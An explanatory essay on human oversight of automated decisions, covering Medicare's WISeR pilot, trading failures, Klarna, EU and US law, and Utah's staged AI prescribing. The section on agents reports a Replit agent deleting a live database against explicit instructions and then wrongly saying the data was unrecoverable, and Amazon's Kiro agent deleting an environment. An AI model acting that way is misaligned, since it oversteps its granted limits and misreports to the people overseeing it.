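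The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, contrasts this with Medicare's usual contractors, who are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. Under the safeguards listed in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor earns nothing for an overturned refusal.

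Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 10%, so it earns $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. If it refuses a valid request and the doctor gives up, it keeps the $100. If the doctor resubmits and succeeds, the contractor earns nothing and must pay perhaps $30 for a second review. Wrongful refusals are profitable on average if more than 23% of doctors give up.

CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low scores for accuracy and speed. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. According to EFF, the records show that these cuts are only 5% to 10%. In the example, a 10% cut raises the break-even point only from 23% to 25%. But the cut also reduces what the contractor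 earns from correct refusals, so it deters more than the small rise suggests. CMS can also withhold payment or end a contract.

The pilot's first months went badly. EFF found that one request had waited 83 days for an answer that should have taken three. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

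CMS noticed some of this quickly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected the clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

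In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. The lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, says nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also combine refusals, delays and treatments that doctors did not bother to request.

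The savings may be smaller than the fall in treatments suggests, because refusing some requests does not lower the price of the treatments that are approved. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, because most of the spending is on skin substitutes for wounds, and that spending grew largely through higher prices.

In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The pilot was still running as of early December.

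### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them within months. It based its offers on a model's forecast of the resale price and bore the losses itself when the model was wrong.

A model can be right on average and still ruin a business that buys homes. Suppose it values half of all homes $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept the high offers and reject the low ones, so the business overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. Someone who knows the area can help by spotting what the database lacks, such as a noisy road behind the garden.

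Zillow employed pricing analysts who could correct the prices its algorithms produced. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the company had fallen behind its purchase targets earlier that year and launched a drive to catch up, known internally as Project Ketchup. According to the newspaper, Zillow raised its offers and limited how far analysts could change the algorithms' prices. Shareholders who sued the company made similar allegations. If these accounts are right, Zillow reduced its analysts' authority to correct the model just as it was about to rely on the model most.

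In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In October it stopped making new offers and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. In November it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". He was blaming the forecasts, and his explanation leaves out the company's own decision to buy faster.

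### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reconstructed the firm's failure in an October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no one else checked the work. The eighth server still held old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

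On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending customers' orders, but the old code could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Staff looked for the fault while trading continued, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old code on those too. By the time they stopped the system, about 45 minutes after the opening, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades.

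Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

People supervised the machine throughout and had the authority and every reason to stop it, but they did not know what it was doing, and their first remedy made things worse. Wiener's warning that operators may not know when to turn a machine off until too late fits this case better than his own example of a bottle factory. A simple limit that stopped trading would have worked better than their judgement. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed that limit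 in less than a second.

### A crash that no program intended

Knight's loss came from one firm's mistake, but in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 most of the programs involved apparently worked as their owners had designed them to. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, traces the crash to the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index.

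At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

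As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped trading in individual shares as a precaution. This was sensible for each firm, but it left almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The German petrol stations' pricing software had also produced a result without any single owner needing to plan it.

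The report's emphasis on one large seller is open to dispute. The British trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, and economists disagree about how much this contributed to the crash. Under either explanation, the crash could have happened without anyone wanting it.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's own software paused trading for five seconds. Nobody had to diagnose the problem or approve the pause. The pause gave buyers enough time to come back, and prices steadied and then began to recover.

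Regulators extended the idea to individual shares within weeks and later refined it. Under current US rules, trades in a large company's shares must usually stay within 5% of their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in them stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

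Such halts let machines make millions of trades that no person approves, while people decide in advance how much can go wrong before trading stops. Halts can also do harm if their thresholds are poorly chosen. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts made it difficult to value funds that held the halted shares. China abandoned its new market-wide halt in January 2016 after four trading days, amid concern that investors were rushing to sell before it took effect.

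A halt also needs a number that quickly reveals trouble, and share prices work well for this. An insurer could use the percentage of requests refused. A contractor that refused more requests than it approved would have exceeded almost any sensible limit. A halt triggered by refusals would make someone review them, though it would not show which ones were wrong.

### Klarna's partial return to people

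*Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month* (2024) reported that the Swedish payments company's assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, which Klarna called the work of 700 full-time agents. By Klarna's figures, customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, came back with the same problem 25% less often and were about as satisfied as with human agents. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

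In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

Both announcements could be accurate. If most questions are simple, such as when a payment is due, a quick machine will raise average satisfaction even if it handles the most difficult tenth badly. Klarna has not published results by type of question, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. They also cannot tell to what extent Klarna brought people back to improve quality or to reassure customers.

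### Agents that deleted things

An AI agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone reads what it proposes. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

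Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days the company announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. The separation matters more than another instruction would, because Lemkin had already given an instruction and nothing in the system enforced it.

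The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had wider access rights than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region.

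Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the agent chose a drastic step and the access rights allowed it. Amazon denied that the AI was to blame, but it afterwards required a colleague's review for access to live systems, which put a second person back into part of the decision.

### Who bore the loss and how soon someone acted

| Case | Who bore most of the loss | What exposed it | First substantial correction |
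|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The firm | Its own trading | 45 minutes |
| Amazon's Kiro | Mostly the firm | The interruption | Hours |
| Zillow | The firm | Unsold homes | Months |
| Flash crash | Investors | Public prices | Seconds, then new rules within weeks |
| Replit | A customer | The customer's posts | Days |
| WISeR | Patients and doctors | Complaints and status reports | Warnings within weeks |
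| Klarna | Customers, then the firm | Service quality | About 15 months |
| nH Predict | Patients, if the allegations are true | A lawsuit and a Senate inquiry | No ruling after three years |
| PxDx | Patients, if the allegations are true | Reporters | No ruling after three years |

Firms that paid for their own errors mostly corrected them quickly, while the two disputes over insurers' refusals have been before the courts for years. This difference fits the economic argument, but three of the cases are hard to reconcile with it.

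Zillow lost its own money on its errors and still took months to stop. Knight could see its losses within minutes, whereas Zillow learned whether it had overpaid for a house only when it came to resell it. This delay is the feedback time in the model of Catalini and colleagues, and it is no shorter when a firm risks its own money. Growth targets can also lead managers to ignore early warnings.

Replit's mistake hurt a customer, yet the company responded within days. Lemkin had a large audience, and he could see at once that the data was gone and show that the agent was responsible. A patient whose claim PxDx refuses has none of these advantages. The refusal looks like any other, and a pattern appears only when thousands are compared.

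Although WISeR's problems fell on patients and doctors, CMS warned the contractors within weeks. Many doctors complained, and the contractors reported to an agency that could withhold their pay. But the warnings were mostly about late letters and broken websites, which are easy to count. Nobody has yet shown how many refusals were wrong. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients still described the trial as "horrendous" in June.

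How soon someone acts therefore seems to depend both on who bears the harm and on whether a person with the power to correct the system can see it. Nine cases are too few to separate these two factors, particularly since all nine became public. The table omits firms that fix their errors quietly and customers who never learned that a machine's decision had harmed them.

CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031 and may add more regions, so it could test directly how much the way it pays contractors affects wrongful refusals. It could pay a fixed fee per review in some randomly chosen regions and a share of savings in others, then have independent doctors re-check a sample of refusals from both groups and compare how many were wrongful.

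## What laws and courts demand of the human decision-maker

A law can make a firm pay for more of the harm its machine does, or it can require a person who can notice the harm and stop it. Legislators have mostly chosen the second approach. Some rules let people refuse a decision that a machine made alone. Others require a firm to appoint supervisors, give reasons, or leave a particular kind of decision to a professional.

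### A right to refuse a machine's decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to some automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. A firm may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

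German law adds an exception that lets insurers decide a claim by machine alone if the customer gets what they asked for. This suits Allianz's pet insurance. An automated refusal has to fit another exception.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, a firm could try to evade it by hiring someone to sign whatever the machine decides. European regulators say in their guidance that a token signature does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person has reviewed the decision, but someone has to prove that the review was nominal.

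In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) blocked another way round the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's worry that this would leave a gap in people's protection. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

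The same reasoning might cover a forecast that an insurer's doctors nearly always follow. But the Court did not say how often people must follow a score for Article 22 to apply, so a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to record more overrides, even bad ones. Most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score made worse decisions than they would have by following it, so a regulator that counted overrides as proof of real review could easily reward bad judgement.

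### Attempts to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, replacing the right to refuse fully automated decisions with rules on when firms may make them. The proposal would also clarify when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automating a loan decision is almost never necessary, because a bank can nearly always have a person decide. The proposal would let the bank automate the decision even when a person could make it.

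The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In a draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, restored the right to refuse and moved the point about contracts to a recital, a passage that explains a law. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move because recitals can influence how courts read a law but do not bind them as its articles do.

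The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart earlier in October. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new one.

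The UK has already relaxed its limits on decisions made by machine alone. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In practice, a person gets involved after the decision instead of before it, and only when someone affected asks.

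### A duty to supervise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not paying pet insurance claims.

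Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a firm can comply by having a person on the loop. It also does not specify how well overseers must perform. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under that test, a firm would have to measure how much harm its overseers prevent, rather than just show that it had appointed them.

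Gaube and colleagues also divide the job into layers. A radiologist might correct the report on one patient, a designer might watch for a decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model. This is more realistic than expecting one reviewer to do everything.

The EU gave final approval to postponing these duties in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody can yet say whether Article 14 improves oversight, because no firm has had to comply with it.

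### A right to reasons

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her poorly (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025.

According to the CJEU, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. The firm might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract with one fewer missed payment. If the firm considers part of the answer a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information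 needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

The ruling deals well with two of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy and lack of technical knowledge. It does less about models that even their makers cannot understand. A firm with such a model can test what would have changed the result, but the test can miss a cause, and the customer has no way to tell. The duty to describe what the firm "actually applied" may therefore favour simpler models, because a firm that uses a short list of rules can comply by disclosing them.

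In the United States, the constitutional right to due process gives people similar protection against government decisions. Houston's school district rated teachers with SAS Institute software that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and it wanted to dismiss those with low ratings. SAS kept the method secret, so the teachers could not check their ratings, and the district did not check them either. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over ratings that the teachers could not verify.

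The judge reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret score for decisions if it can't give people a fair way to challenge them. He did not think SAS had to publish its software. Ending the use of the score is a practical remedy for any kind of opacity, because no one has to explain the model first.

A legal challenge to a secret score can be weaker when a person has the final say. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing even though the defendant could not examine its formula, partly because the judge had other information and was free to disregard the score. This reasoning assumes that judges can tell when to disregard a score, which is difficult without knowing how it was calculated.

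### Refusals that only a doctor may make

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's circumstances. AI may still approve care by itself.

This lopsided rule makes economic sense, because an insurer already has its own reasons to prevent wrong approvals but may gain from wrong refusals.

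The rule's effect depends on how long the doctor spends on each case. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 300,000 refusals in two months, spending about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, those refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 74 doctors over the same two months. The Act sets no minimum time, so regulators would have to infer from the records whether a doctor had really considered the patient.

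California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. They let people find out how a system reached a decision and, with exceptions, opt out of its use. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To prevent that, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

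This is close to a legal definition of real review, though it does not mention time. A firm that meets it is fully exempt from the rules, which gives it a reason to train its reviewers properly. The exemption also gives less careful firms a reason to claim they have done this when they have not.

### Supervisors who lend their names

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight they call for. The policies nevertheless "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can answer criticism of its tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the decision and that the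 planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan for public approval.

The experiments on weak human checking support the first half of the argument, but they do not show that oversight always fails. In Allegheny County, for example, call workers caught many of their tool's wrong scores. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since an agency with staff like these could produce the evidence. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because it assumes that without the rule the agency would have given up the tool, when it might have used it with no one watching.

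In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a supervisor a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of a system they did not really control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber's arrangement depended on someone watching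 attentively for whole shifts, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people cannot do this.

Gaube and colleagues say the same arrangement gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A nominal reviewer may therefore be worse than none in one respect, because if no person had approved the decision, investigators would have to look at the people who built the system and chose to use it.

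Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a firm makes itself sound kinder to the environment than it is. The phrase comes from control engineering, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine, so a person can literally be part of the loop. When a bank refuses a loan, they argue, nothing comparable flows back. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

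That question is more useful than the argument about the metaphor. Many organisations do have a kind of loop. A bank, for example, learns which borrowers repay and adjusts its lending. Wilson and colleagues' legal argument is stronger. They point out that because some GDPR protections apply only to "solely" automated decisions, firms have an incentive to mention a human without saying what that person did. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because the person affected still has to find out what the human did.

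### What a named person can still provide

Defenders of human decision-makers can accept all the evidence about accuracy and still want a person to decide. Someone who loses a benefit may need to explain something the form has no box for, and only a person with authority over the case can act on the explanation. Many people also feel that a decision about their liberty or livelihood should come from someone who can understand what it means to them. A named official has a reason to care about the result, because they can face questions in court or lose their job.

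Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that debates about oversight usually centre on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. A more accurate machine would not by itself make this possible.

Nominal review provides none of this, because nobody hears the patient, and the patient learns little from the doctor's name about who really decided. The argument is much stronger for a proper appeal than for routine approval, and appeals can also take less staff time. Suppose a machine refuses 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours. If 4% of applicants appeal and each gets an hour with an official, the appeals would take 4,000 hours, and each of those applicants would get six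 times as much of a reviewer's time.

Appeals alone are a weak check because many people with a good case never appeal, as in Michigan, where the letters did not adequately explain how. Suppose half of the 4,000 appeals succeed, and officials also re-examine a random 200 of the 96,000 refusals that nobody appealed and find 20 of them wrong. That suggests about 9,600 more wrong refusals that the agency would not have found through appeals.

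### Paying for the result

A law can also let a firm choose its own safeguards and make it pay when they fail. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it did not need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake to hold the airline liable.

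Suppose a medical system seriously injures one patient in 20,000, and each injury costs $1 million. If the firm is liable for the full amount, each decision costs it an average of $50. A doctor's review that costs $15 and prevents a third of the injuries saves about $17 in injury costs, so the firm will pay for it. If the review prevents only a fifth, it saves $10, and the firm will drop it and look for a better check. A rule that requires a reviewer makes the firm spend the $15 in both cases.

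Europe has moved only partly in this direction. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that the draft excluded many systems in which a human played a part, which gave firms another reason to say that a human was involved. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, so opacity can count against the maker. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who wrongly loses a loan or a job has to rely on other laws.

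Insurance can make liability effective even for firms that could not afford a large payout. An insurer that will have to pay for a system's errors has reason to inspect the system and charge less for a safer one. But a fault in one widely used model, unlike one doctor's carelessness, can harm patients at a thousand hospitals in the same week, and insurers find it hard to spread losses that occur together. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

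### Handing over in stages

In a Utah pilot, the amount of human review depends on the machine's record. The state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

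For the first 100 patients, the doctor reviews the AI's prescription before treatment starts. Reviewing it afterwards gives less protection, because the patient may already be using the wrong cream by then. The state limits the harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

How much the early stages can establish depends on how common bad prescriptions are. If a share p of prescriptions are bad, the chance that n patients in a row get good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ.

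| True share of bad prescriptions | Chance that the first 100 include none | Chance that the first 500 include none |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

A hundred good prescriptions in a row are therefore decent evidence that fewer than 3% are bad, and 500 in a row that fewer than about 0.6% are. Neither run is much evidence about an error that affects one patient in a thousand. The table is also accurate only if the doctor recognises every bad prescription, which the experiments on human checking make doubtful.

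Suppose the service treats 2,000 patients a week and a doctor checks a random sample of 50. If a fault makes 5% of prescriptions bad, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, but about 100 patients will have received a bad prescription that week. If only two prescriptions a week are bad, the chance falls to about 5%. It would then take about 20 weeks on average to find the first, by which time about 40 patients would have been affected.

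One bad prescription in a sample is also hard to interpret. If 1% of prescriptions are bad even in normal weeks, about 39% of samples will include at least one. The state could decide in advance to restore full approval whenever a sample contains three or more bad prescriptions. This would bring back full approval after only about 1.4% of normal weeks, but it would also miss the 5% fault in more than half of the weeks when it was present. A larger sample would reduce both false alarms and missed faults.

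Choosing the sample carefully can help more than enlarging it. Suppose the two bad prescriptions each week always go to patients in a group of 100 for whom some acne treatments are unsafe, such as pregnant women. If all 50 of the doctor's checks come from that group, the chance of finding at least one bad prescription rises from 5% to 75%. This works only if the doctor knows which group to check, so some checks should stay random in case the faults are elsewhere. If Nolla changes the model after the 500th patient, the state would have good reason to restart the count.
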